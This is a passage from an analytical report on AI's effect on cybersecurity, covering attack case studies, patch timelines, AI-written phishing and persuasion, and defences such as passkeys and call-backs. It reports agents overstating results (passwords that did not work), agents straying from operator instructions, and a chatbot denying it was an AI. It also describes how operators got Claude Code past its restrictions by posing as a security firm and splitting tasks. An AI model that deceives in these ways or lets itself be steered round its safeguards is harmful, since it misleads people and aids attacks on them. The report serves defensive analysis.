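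Developers also rate their own models. OpenAI's safety rules have two relevant levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and other earlier models High, but concluded in its safety report on GPT-6 Astra that the new model meets the Critical threshold if it has the right tools and access.

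The rating is OpenAI's judgement of its own product, but an outside company, Irregular, also measured a large improvement. Irregular worked with OpenAI on the tests, which used 226 challenges based on real systems. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The new model still failed about three-fifths of the challenges.

Most attackers can't use these models as the testers did, because AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop the Astra models from helping with attacks. But anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and try to remove its restrictions. In July 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warned that this did not predict whether open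 models would match the more recent jumps. Haigh nevertheless expects open models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. If he is right, restrictions on the leading models delay attackers by months, and this helps defenders only if they use the time to prepare.

### Use in real attacks

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations and broke into a few. To get past the model's restrictions, the operators pretended to work for a legitimate security firm and divided the attack into tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

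The operators relied mostly on ordinary hacking tools, not new exploits, and the model made mistakes. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so people had to check its results. When a model searches software for flaws, a crash detector weeds out false claims, but an agent has no equally reliable way to test whether a document is secret. Information about the case comes largely from Anthropic itself, and some security researchers complained that the company published too little technical evidence.

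In May 2026, Google reported a zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. The exploit contained errors that probably hindered its use. The case suggests that the use of AI to develop exploits had spread beyond laboratories and security companies, but it is weak evidence that attackers could already do it well.

Routine attacks seem to have increased quickly. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* says the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. The attackers used software that connects a language model to conventional hacking tools and lets the model plan steps, examine the results and adapt. Some attacks interrupted services or gave intruders a foothold. According to the NCSC, the weaknesses were not new and the tools gave attackers no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked, but the attacks were faster, more persistent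 and cheaper.

ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the NCSC heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Part of the rise may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI, and the count excludes attacks in which nobody noticed AI was involved. The prime minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled an attack that disrupted Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in November, but the government had not finished its investigation or named the tools.

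Apart from break-ins by AI systems that were themselves being tested, these reports describe attackers who are less sophisticated than the best test results suggest they could be. The restrictions on the leading models are probably one reason. Another is that attackers rarely need a zero-day. Many companies install updates late, so an agent that tries old flaws on thousands of them will often find one that still works. The shortage of AI-made zero-days in known attacks is therefore weak evidence that attackers couldn't make them.

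## Can flaws be fixed before they are exploited?

Criminals can successfully exploit old flaws because many machines get fixes slowly. Before a fix can protect a machine, someone has to find the flaw, report it, repair it and release the repair, and then the machine's owner has to install it. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but most of the delay comes after a flaw is found.

### From discovery to installation

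Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the program's maker in private and publishes the details only after the maker has had time to prepare a patch. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) calls this responsible disclosure. The alternative is full disclosure, in which the finder publishes at once to force the maker to act. According to Apiiro's *Patchmageddon*, the details are usually published about 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after the patch comes out. While the maker prepares the patch, the program's users don't know about the flaw.

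The maker first has to confirm the report. Then someone writes a fix, checks that it removes the flaw without breaking anything else, and releases a new version. If the flaw is in a component that other programs include, the makers of those programs have to wait for the fixed component before releasing their own new versions.

After a patch is released, the machine's owner still has to hear about it, perhaps test it, and find a time when the machine can restart. This delay almost disappears when the company that makes the software also runs it. GitHub, a service where programmers store code, repaired its own site within six hours of researchers reporting a serious flaw, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec. Customers who ran GitHub's software on their own servers had to install the update themselves.

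Suppose a maker takes one day to confirm a flaw, ten to write the repair, and five to test and release it, and a typical owner then takes 43 days to install it. The process takes 59 days. If AI could confirm the flaw and write the repair in an hour, the process would still take about 48 days.

### What a fix gives away

Attackers can learn where to look for a flaw by comparing the software before and after a patch, and researchers had partly automated that comparison by 2008. An AI agent can now also work out why a change matters and write the exploit. It can then test the exploit on both versions, since a correct one should work on the old version and fail on the new one. John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, considers working backwards from a patch much easier than finding a zero-day, according to Entrevue's *Autonomous AI agents used to hack French sites,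 Google sounds the alarm*.

Software makers can't hide a flaw by releasing its patch quietly, because the patch contains the changed code. Leaving the flaw unrepaired would be worse, because anyone who found it could use it indefinitely. Makers therefore have to release the patch and hope that owners install it before attackers have studied it.

### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut is software that many schools and companies use to manage printing. Its maker published an advisory about two flaws on 27 August 2026. Together, the flaws let an attacker run commands on a print server remotely without a password, according to Clubic's *Google a repéré des pirates*. GreyNoise, a security company that uses decoy machines to watch attackers, reconstructed what one attacker did next.

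At 14:44 UTC on 31 August the attacker set up an empty workspace and downloaded the advisory and the versions of PaperCut from before and after the fix. His AI agents ran on Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, but used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They compared the two versions, wrote exploits, tested them on patched and unpatched servers, and compiled lists of targets. He also had a small practice network with a vulnerable PaperCut server. At 18:39, just under four hours after he started, he was running commands on a victim's server in Australia. A little over two hours later he had administrator rights over that victim's whole Windows network.

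The main campaign began at 08:30 the next morning. Hundreds of agents took part, and they got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of 2 September the attacker had compromised at least 440 PaperCut installations in 48 countries. Nearly half the installations belonged to schools, universities and other educational bodies.

Getting into the print server didn't always give the attacker the rest of the network. GreyNoise saw him gain administrator rights over the network at only 12 organisations, in 5 to 144 minutes each. He had not yet followed up on many of the break-ins, so he didn't necessarily fail everywhere else.

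GreyNoise observed the times, tools and victims, but it inferred that the attacker probably spoke Russian. It doesn't know whether he planned to steal data himself or pass the access to others. How much he did personally is also unclear. The system prompted him for permission to continue at least once, and he had a list of 28 countries to avoid. GreyNoise's table of victims places 20 of the 440 installations in those countries. GreyNoise attributes this to agents departing from their instructions, though some of the addresses may have been recorded under the wrong country.

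The first break-in came four days after the advisory mostly because of when this attacker started. Clubic reports that researchers, including the security company Huntress, used AI to write working exploits within 24 hours of the disclosure. An attacker who began on 27 August with the same tools might have broken into his first server that night.

### An unattended attacker, and a flood of fakes

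In September 2026, Google had "not yet observed" criminals using fully autonomous attack systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers had crossed "a significant threshold".

Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google's investigators found an unprotected server with a system they named exploit_agent. The system compared popular web applications before and after each patch to look for the flaw, then drafted an exploit and ran it, with no person approving the steps. The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for guessing passwords and keeping hidden access to websites. Comments in Russian described the system as a pilot.

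Google inferred from the victims' data that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. But NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google did not establish that an exploit written by the system led to the data theft. Google also did not say how many break-ins succeeded, and Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* adds that the Russian comments are poor evidence of where the operator came from. The headline of Otto (2026), *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, therefore seems too strong. The server is good evidence that somebody built a system to attack without supervision and that the same operator had stolen data, but it is weaker evidence that the system stole the data.

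A patch can give away information about a flaw before the fix is officially released. In PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, researchers found two critical flaws with AI's help, and PHP's developers released the fix on 21 October. Clubic reports that a preliminary version of the corrected code was already circulating, and that both researchers and attackers compared it with the old code to try to write an exploit. PHP's developers work in the open, so it is difficult to keep a fix secret until everyone can install it.

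After the release, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online, and most did not work. They were probably AI-generated. Help Net Security reports that the security community had to check each one. The fakes probably took up more of defenders' time than attackers', because an attacker can stop at the first exploit that works, while a defender may have to examine them all to find out whether any work.

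### Two clocks that start at different times

Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, measures the average time from the release of a patch to the first known exploitation of the flaw. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) lists Mandiant's averages as 63 days in 2018–19, 32 days in 2021–22, 5 days in 2023 and −1 day in 2024. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates −7 days for 2025.

The figure is negative because exploitation began, on average, a week before a patch was available. The average can be negative even if attackers exploit most flaws after the patch. Suppose they exploit eight flaws five days after the patch and two flaws 55 days before it. The average is (8 × 5 − 2 × 55) ÷ 10 = −7 days, yet prompt installation would still have helped with eight of the ten.

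CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of flaws known to be under attack. The security company Rapid7 found a median of 5.0 days between a flaw's publication and its appearance on that list. This doesn't contradict Mandiant's figure of minus seven days, which is a mean and measures a different interval.

Owners have been getting slower at fixing flaws. Verizon's annual report on data breaches found that the median time for a flaw to be "fully patched" rose from 32 days to 43. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38% the year before. Verizon (2026) also found that 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, which put exploitation ahead of stolen passwords for the first time in the report's 19 years.

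Workload seems to explain much of the delay. The security company Qualys contributed over a billion repair records to Verizon's research. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that the number of flaws needing repair, counted separately for each affected machine, grew almost eightfold in four years, while the median time from detecting one to closing it stayed at nine days. Abbasi concludes that only automated repair can close the gap, though Qualys sells tools for managing repairs and so has an interest in that conclusion.

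The nine-day and 43-day figures can both be right. If a company updates 99 of its 100 machines within nine days and the last one on day 43, the typical machine is patched within nine days, but the flaw is not fully patched until day 43.

AI probably had little to do with the figures for 2025. Verizon's data predate the most capable models, and Kutscher does not regard 2025 as a year when AI directly caused breaches. The 2026 figures are more worrying. According to Clubic, Google found that the number of flaws disclosed and exploited almost doubled between January and August, while zero-days rose more slowly, from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 (though August had 22). Clubic concludes that most of the increase came from known flaws. This could be because AI is helping attackers study patches, but it could also be because people are disclosing more flaws.

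### How quickly would owners have to install?

Suppose owners install a patch at random times, so that the share of machines still open halves in each equal period. If the median installation time is *m* days, the share open after *t* days is

2^(−t/m).

With a median of *m* = 43 days, about 94% of machines (2^(−4/43)) are still open on day four, when the PaperCut attacks began. For 90% to be closed by then, 2^(−4/m) has to equal 0.1, which requires a median of 4 ÷ log₂10, or about 1.2 days.

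Verizon's 43 days is a pessimistic figure for individual machines because it measures the time to fully patch a flaw. Qualys found 35% of its cases still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, which would match a median of about 18.5 days. The table includes both figures, along with the nine days Qualys measured from detection to closure.

| Median installation time | Open after 1 day | Open after 4 days | Open after 28 days |
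|---|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 98% | 94% | 64% |
| 18.5 days | 96% | 86% | 35% |
| 9 days | 93% | 73% | 12% |
| 1.2 days | 56% | 10% | Almost none |

Even with the nine-day median, nearly three-quarters of machines are still vulnerable on the fourth day, so which median is right hardly matters by then. If attackers arrive after four hours, the time the PaperCut attacker's work took, patching 90% of machines in time requires a median of about 72 minutes. People who test patches and wait for approval can't work that quickly.

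The formula is too optimistic because it has the open share shrinking towards zero, while Abbasi reports that about 9% of cases, or 47 million, have no near prospect of repair. Some owners have forgotten the machine exists, and others can't update it. An open machine won't always be compromised, though, because the attacker has to find it and be able to reach it.

### Shortening the wait

Automatic updates are the most direct remedy, because they install patches without waiting for the owner to decide. Google recommends them to people who run websites, including small ones, according to Journal de l'Économie's *Un seuil important a été dépassé*. They would have stopped the PaperCut campaign on any server where they had installed the patch by 31 August.

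Owners sometimes have good reason to delay updates, though. An update can break a hospital's booking system, and an automatic one could break it in every hospital on the same night. An update may also contain malicious code. Slow adoption of new releases kept the XZ Utils backdoor out of the main stable versions of Linux, and automatic updates within a day would have removed that protection.

Fast updates still seem safer for most software connected to the internet, because attacks on known flaws are common and poisoned updates are rare. A maker can limit the danger by sending an update to a small share of machines first and watching them for a few hours, but this gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw on machines still waiting for the patch.

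A temporary blocking rule can protect a machine before its owner installs the patch. A web application firewall is a filter that sits in front of a server and rejects requests that look like attacks. The company that runs the filter can add a rule for a new flaw and protect all its customers at once, without changing their software. GreyNoise reports that Cloudflare's filter defeated the PaperCut attacker in at least one case. But a rule recognises only certain forms of an attack, and an agent that can try thousands of variations may find one that gets through. Even so, a rule is useful if it delays the attacker until the patch is in place. Taking the vulnerable server off the internet for a few days is more reliable, and for a print server it may cause very little disruption.

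AI can also write the repairs, as the systems in DARPA's contest did for most of the planted flaws they found. Menders describes a 2025 experiment that gave AI agents 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards. OpenAI's Codex repaired 90% of them when told about the flaw, but detected only 5% on its own. This suggests that finding flaws was harder than repairing them, though the gap has probably narrowed because models have since become much better at finding flaws. Somebody still has to decide whether to trust a repair, and the repair protects a machine only if its owner installs it.

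### A head start for defenders

AI developers can also let defenders use a new model before attackers can. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) began on 7 April with companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and gave more than 40 other organisations access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. In October it moved to three levels of access, which security professionals can apply for.

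Flaws can be found much faster than they are fixed. When the project began, over 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched, though this figure predates the partners' work. Firefox is a more encouraging case, since a single release fixed all 50 kinds of crash in Anthropic's exploit-writing test. But Firefox has paid staff and normally updates itself, and few of the programs Mythos Preview examined have both advantages.

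The head start lasts only until attackers have a comparable model. In July, AISI estimated that freely downloadable models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that held for Mythos Preview, comparable open models would have arrived between early August and early November. Suppose a partner found a flaw on the first day and the maker released a patch 90 days later. With a median installation time of 43 days, about 62% of machines would still be unpatched if a comparable open model arrived after four months, and about 14% if it arrived after seven.

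Some attackers don't have to wait for an open model, because criminals steal access to other companies' AI accounts and resell it, and exploit_agent was connected to several leading models. Help Net Security reports prices between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens, the small pieces of text that providers count to measure usage. Restricting a model to approved users makes such theft harder but not impossible.

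Early access also helps much more with zero-days than with n-days. Every flaw that a Glasswing partner repairs produces a patch, and an attacker can study the patch with a weaker model than the one that found the flaw. The PaperCut attacker used a DeepSeek model. Finding and fixing more flaws is still worthwhile, because attackers could discover and exploit any that remain. But more fixes mean more patches for owners to install, and owners were already falling behind in 2025.

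### Too many reports for too few people

Volunteers maintain much of the software that companies depend on, and they can't hire staff when the number of flaw reports rises. The Linux kernel's security list is already overloaded with AI-found bugs. *Security Stagflation*, from the Center for Internet Security, attributes the closure of several reward programmes for people who report flaws to such backlogs, including the programme for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data.

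If a maintainer can handle ten reports a week and 35 arrive, the backlog grows by 25 a week. After six weeks it contains 150 reports, and a new one has to wait 15 weeks, which is longer than the 90 days that finders usually allow before publishing a flaw. From then on, finders who keep to that deadline will publish flaws that the maintainer has not yet looked at.

Incorrect reports also take up places in the queue. *AXE* (2026) proposes having AI agents try to exploit each reported flaw in a web application, so that a maintainer can start with the reports that have a working demonstration. This should save time, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that the flaw is harmless. Each successful attempt also produces a working exploit for an unfixed flaw, and the maintainer then has to keep that exploit secret.

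People who report flaws help more when they include a tested repair. Paying maintainers would also help. Anthropic's $4 million is a start, though it is small compared with the $100 million the company committed to use of the model. Without such help, better tools for finding flaws may mainly add to the backlog of unfixed ones.

### Equipment that stays open

None of these remedies helps when a machine can't be patched. Its maker may have gone out of business, or a safety regulator may have approved a hospital scanner only with its present software. Some factory controllers can't be updated without halting production. Flaws in such machines effectively stay open forever, so an attacker has unlimited time to exploit them.

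The owner can put a filter in front of the machine, keep it off the internet or replace it. Only replacement removes the flaw, and it may cost more than the owner can afford. The other two work only if nobody finds a way around them, as somebody did at Natanz.

Owners of routers and other devices at the edge of a network can usually patch them, but often can't tell whether an intruder got in first. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, 14 of them in such devices. They think the true number for these devices was higher, because most can't run software that detects intruders. Kutscher describes malware on network devices that routinely survived restarts and standard clean-up and went unnoticed for nearly 400 days.

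A patch keeps new intruders out but doesn't remove one who is already inside. The PaperCut attacker collected login details from 280 of the 440 installations and sometimes waited days before using his access. An owner who patched the server on 3 September would still have had to find out what the attacker had taken, change any stolen passwords and limit what they gave access to.

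## Can people be protected from machine-made deception?

An attacker who finds every machine patched can still persuade an employee to type a password into a fake website or pay a fake invoice. The intruders at RSA started with two emails to junior staff. A convincing deception used to take a lot of work for each victim, and AI now does most of it.

### What AI changes

A fraudster working alone had to choose between reaching many people and deceiving each of them well. He could send one clumsy message to a million addresses, or spend an hour reading about one finance clerk and then write to her about a project she was working on. An AI agent can do the research and the writing for thousands of clerks at once, in fluent Danish or Korean, and answer every reply within minutes. Other software imitates a person's voice or face from recordings, so recognising the boss's voice no longer shows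 that the boss is calling.

Recipients can't count on noticing that a machine wrote a message. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, asked 25 people whether text messages written for them came from GPT-4 or from student authors. The participants guessed no better than chance.

### Experiments with email

Three experiments show how well AI-written phishing emails work. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) tested an email offering a Starbucks gift card on 112 people at a university. GPT-4 wrote some versions, and people following a set of rules for deceptive messages wrote others. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested 101 people, recruited mostly through universities, who were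 told to expect targeted marketing emails. An AI tool searched the web for each target, compiled a profile and wrote an email to match it.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a far larger trial on the 7,741 employees of a German university. Their tool looked up each email address in a search engine, read the first five results and wrote a personalized email to each of the 3,310 employees in the main test group. The table gives the share of recipients who clicked the link.

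| Study | Ordinary scam mail | Targeted mail written by people | Mail written by AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 2023 | 19–28% | 69–79% | 30–44% |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues, 2026 | 3.7–4.1% | 24.2% | 10.0% |

In the 2024 study, letting a person improve the AI's emails raised the click rate only from 54% to 56%. The automated emails seem to have caught up with the experts', but each group had only about 25 people, so a 54% result is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 73%. The experts also sent the same email to everyone in their group, while the AI wrote a different one for each person.

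The German trial made a fairer comparison. A researcher who specialises in phishing got the same kind of information as the AI, spent seven minutes on each of 100 emails, and did more than twice as well as the AI. The AI was a set of freely available models running on the researchers' own computers, so a stronger model might have narrowed the gap. The click rates were probably lower than in the other studies because the university had warned staff a week earlier and told them to delete anything suspicious. However, it also let the emails past its spam filter.

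The AI's main advantage in that trial was its low cost. If the researcher's time were worth $30 an hour, each hand-written email would have cost $3.50 and each click about $14. The automated emails cost about $0.03 each, or $0.30 a click. Writing to all 3,310 people by hand would have taken nearly ten working weeks. Heiding and colleagues estimated in their 2024 study that automation could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable.

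Personal details don't always help the attacker. In the German trial, the employees with the most public information about them were the least likely to click on a personalised email. Francia, Hansen and colleagues examined the effect of detail more closely in *Engineered Persuasion* (September 2026). They had 180 American workers judge fake emails that GPT-4o had written from details the workers supplied. The least personal emails mentioned only the workplace, while the most personal also gave the recipient's name, job and responsibilities, a colleague's name and a shared project.

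Over 1,436 evaluations, the odds that someone would choose to open the link rose 28% with each of the three steps up in personal detail. If 20% of people would open the link in the least personal email, about 34% would open the link in the most personal one. But a wrong or vague detail made people suspicious. Participants knew every email was fake and only said what they would do, so the study can't show how many would click at work.

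### Phone calls and long conversations

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, connected GPT-4 to speech recognition and an artificial voice and had it phone 240 people. Each person played a secretary at an invented company and took three calls, one of which was an attempt to get a secret such as a password. Of those told only to be professional, 77% gave the secret away. Of those told that phone fraudsters had already attacked the company and that staff had to protect its information, 33% still did. A successful call cost the attacker $0.50 to $1.16.

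The secrets were invented, so the secretaries risked nothing by revealing them, and their job in the exercise was to help callers. Real employees would probably be more careful. But the voices and models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones are better.

Some frauds take weeks of conversation. In a romance-baiting scam, the fraudster befriends the victim online and later recommends a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, most of whom had been trafficked. At one site the researchers examined, 87% of the staff found victims and gained their trust, largely through text chat. Senior staff then took over to get the money.

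The researchers then tested whether an AI could do the chatting. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two new acquaintances, without knowing that one was an AI. The AI split its messages into short bursts, added typing errors and waited a few minutes before answering. On the last day, each acquaintance asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. 46% did so when the AI asked, compared with 18% when the human asked.

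That is a difference of about six people. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced fraudsters, and they recommended a different app from the AI's. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that AI gains trust better than a criminal does, but fairly good evidence that it can keep up the pretence for a week. One volunteer asked their new friend about using AI and believed the denial. An attacker repeating the patient deception behind the XZ Utils backdoor could use AI to keep up many such friendships at once.

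### Could an AI talk its way past a trained guard?

AI systems have also beaten skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for British policies in text chats with members of the public. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics and had prepared for about eight hours. Compared with a chat about something else, they moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more than they did.

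Most of the advantage seems to have come from speed. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours studying its methods. The unlimited AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the limited one about 12. Accuracy made little difference, because people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

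The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising money for a charity, but the donations came out of a £1 bonus. Agreeing with a policy or giving away a few pence is much easier than breaking a rule when doing so could get someone fired. A guard can also refuse without winning the argument, by saying that the rules forbid the request and then not replying further. The people in the study had volunteered for a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. A 13-point shift in opinion can't be converted into the chance that a guard opens a door.

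This is only partly reassuring, because most frauds don't ask anyone to knowingly break a rule. They make the caller look like someone the guard should let in, so a guard who would never give in to an argument may still let an impostor in. In the AI-box games, where a person plays a confined AI and asks for release, the guard at least knows who is asking. A fraudster also needs the guard to believe him for only a few minutes, so persuasion can work even if its effect fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

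The attacker can also try many guards. If each guard has a 1% chance of letting an impostor in, an attacker who tries one at each of 300 companies has about a 95% chance of getting past at least one.

### Two frauds

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer. He suspected phishing until he joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the CFO and other colleagues. Everyone else on the call was fake. He made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, about US$25 million, and discovered the fraud when he checked with head office.

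Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had prepared the video from existing recordings and barely interacted with the employee. They therefore needed much less advanced technology than they would have needed to fake a live conversation convincingly. The employee was right to want more evidence than an email, but that evidence came from the same people who had sent the email.

The other case involved no fake faces. According to a lawsuit that the household-products company Clorox filed in 2025, someone phoned its help desk in August 2023 pretending to be an employee who had no password. Clorox says the help desk, run by the contractor Cognizant, gave the caller a password without checking who he was, and also reset the extra protection on the account. Clorox puts its losses from the resulting attack at about $380 million. Cognizant denies responsibility and blames Clorox's own security.

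Nothing suggests that the caller used AI. If the lawsuit is right, an AI caller with an ordinary synthetic voice could have got the same password and phoned hundreds of other help desks that day.

### How much do training and filters help?

Many companies send their staff fake phishing emails and show a lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. The researchers randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group, which saw only an error page after clicking. The trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's.

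Whether employees were fooled depended far more on the email than on their training. A fake request about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while a fake change to the holiday policy fooled 30.8%. Over half the time, employees closed the lesson page in less than ten seconds. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click the next time, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The required yearly security course made no detectable difference.

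By the end, 56% of the staff had clicked at least once. If every employee had a 10% chance of clicking each month, independently of earlier months, the figure would be 57%. So it seems most clicks didn't come from a small group of gullible people whom the hospital could have retrained.

The small benefit of training nearly disappears when an attacker needs only one click. If the attacker writes to 100 people and each has a 10% chance of clicking, at least one will almost certainly click. This is still true if training lowers each person's chance to 8.3%.

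Other trials of training have produced conflicting results. Ho and colleagues cite a 15-month study of 14,000 employees in which the trained group did worse than the untrained one, and several studies without proper control groups in which people improved. Without a proper control group, it is hard to credit the training, because click rates can also fall when later fake emails are easier to spot. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* also points out that employees often get training because they have just done something risky, so comparing them with their colleagues is misleading.

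Timing may explain why the warnings worked better in the phone experiment. Those participants heard the warning minutes before the call, while most employees took their course months before the phishing email arrived.

Training may be more useful if it teaches people to report suspicious messages. According to *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), reports allow a rapid response and help protect everyone else. If one employee in a hundred reports an email, the security team can delete it from the other 99 inboxes. AI weakens this defence by writing a different email to each person, although the emails may still share a link or a sender that the team can block.

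Software can also screen emails before people read them. In the 2024 study by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true false-alarm rate could have been as high as 15%. Filters also struggle when each message is harmless on its own. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three popular safety filters, and none flagged any of the conversations.

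### A login that leaves nothing to steal

Training can't prevent every mistake, so some safeguards are designed to work even when a person believes the lie. One is the *passkey*, which replaces the password with a pair of mathematically linked keys. The user's device creates the pair when she sets up the account, then keeps the private key and gives the website the public one. Anyone with the public key can check a signature made with the private key, but can't feasibly forge one.

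Suppose a customer's bank is at bank.example. She logs in as follows:

1. She opens the bank's page, and the bank sends her browser a *challenge*, a random number that it will accept only once.
2. The browser checks which site it is really connected to and asks her device for a passkey belonging to that site.
3. The device asks her to confirm with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. This check happens on the device, and the bank never receives the fingerprint or PIN.
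4. The device uses the private key to sign the challenge together with the address of the site.
5. The bank uses the public key to check the signature, and also checks that the challenge and the address are the right ones. Then it lets her in.

Suppose a perfect message sends her to bank-login.example, which looks exactly like the bank's site. If she had a password and a six-digit code from her phone, she would type both, and the false site could pass them to the real bank within seconds. With a passkey, the browser looks for a key belonging to bank-login.example and finds none. The false site can fetch a genuine challenge from the bank, but if it asks for the bank's passkey, the browser refuses because the addresses don't match. Even if the false site obtained a signature made for its own address, the bank would reject it because the signature includes that address.

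A passkey protects the customer's login even if she is completely deceived. She can't read the private key to a caller, because she never sees it. Passkeys therefore block this kind of attack rather than just slow it down. Sending more messages, or better-written ones, wouldn't help the attacker, as long as the browser and device work correctly and the bank accepts no weaker login.

The last condition often fails. Many sites that offer passkeys still accept passwords, so an attacker can use a fake site to tell a customer that passkeys aren't working and ask for her password. Once she logs in to the real site, malicious software on her computer can copy the small file that keeps her logged in. If she stores her passkeys in an online account to use them on all her devices, that account needs equally good protection. Passkeys also verify only who is logging in, so they don't help if a fraudster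 persuades her to log in to her real bank and send him money.

### Requests for money

For payments, companies can use procedures that make the decision depend on something other than how convincing the request is.

With call-back, an employee who receives an unusual request ends the conversation, looks up the sender's number in a record made before the request arrived, and phones to ask whether it is genuine. A cloned voice doesn't help the attacker, because the employee relies on the number, not the voice. People sometimes do something like this without being told to. In the phone experiment, 48 of the 116 people who kept the secret did so by offering to transfer the caller to a colleague or asking for the request by email, and the AI hung up.

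A call to head office on a known number before the first transfer would probably have prevented Arup's loss. Such a call doesn't help if the attacker has taken over the number, or wrote a month earlier to say that the supplier had a new one. Staff should therefore call the old number before changing it in their records. Employees may also skip the call because the finance chief is in a hurry, so the payment system should block the transfer until someone has recorded the call.

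Approval by two people helps most when an attacker has to deceive each of them separately. If a fraud has a 10% chance of fooling each approver, and the chances are independent, it has a 1% chance of fooling both. The chances are not independent if both approvers join the same fake video call, or if the second approves whatever the first has approved. If the second is fooled nine times out of ten when the first is, adding the second approver only reduces the fraud's chance of success from 10% to 9%. At Arup, a second approver on the call would have seen the same familiar faces.

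The second approver should therefore use different evidence, for example by calling someone the first approver hasn't spoken to. Call-backs can still fail if a fraudster has deceived the real finance chief about a supplier's bank account. If both approvers call him, he will vouch for the false request because he believes it is correct, and both will approve it in good faith.

An enforced delay holds a payment to a new recipient for, say, 24 hours, while the account's owner is notified through another channel. The attacker can't shorten the wait by working faster. Many frauds depend on urgency, and a day gives the victim time to mention the payment to someone. But the delay only helps if somebody checks the payment during it. About a week passed between the first message to the Arup employee and the discovery of the fraud, so a one-day hold without a call to head office might only have postponed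 the loss. A victim of romance baiting who has trusted the fraudster for two months will probably still trust him a day later. Companies also make exceptions for urgent payments, and a fraudster will claim that his is urgent.

### Lost keys and help desks

Every login system has to let people back in when they lose their phone or forget their PIN. A caller who persuades the help desk to register a new passkey on his own device doesn't have to defeat the old one. Strengthening the ordinary login gives attackers more reason to go through account recovery.

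The simplest remedy is for users to need the help desk less often. A user can register a second passkey in advance, for example on a small hardware key, and keep it somewhere safe. For users without a spare, the help desk can call back on the number in the personnel records, ask a manager to confirm in person, or wait a day while the system alerts all the user's existing devices. These checks work better if the software disables the reset button until someone completes them, because then a caller can't get a reset just by charming or frightening the agent.

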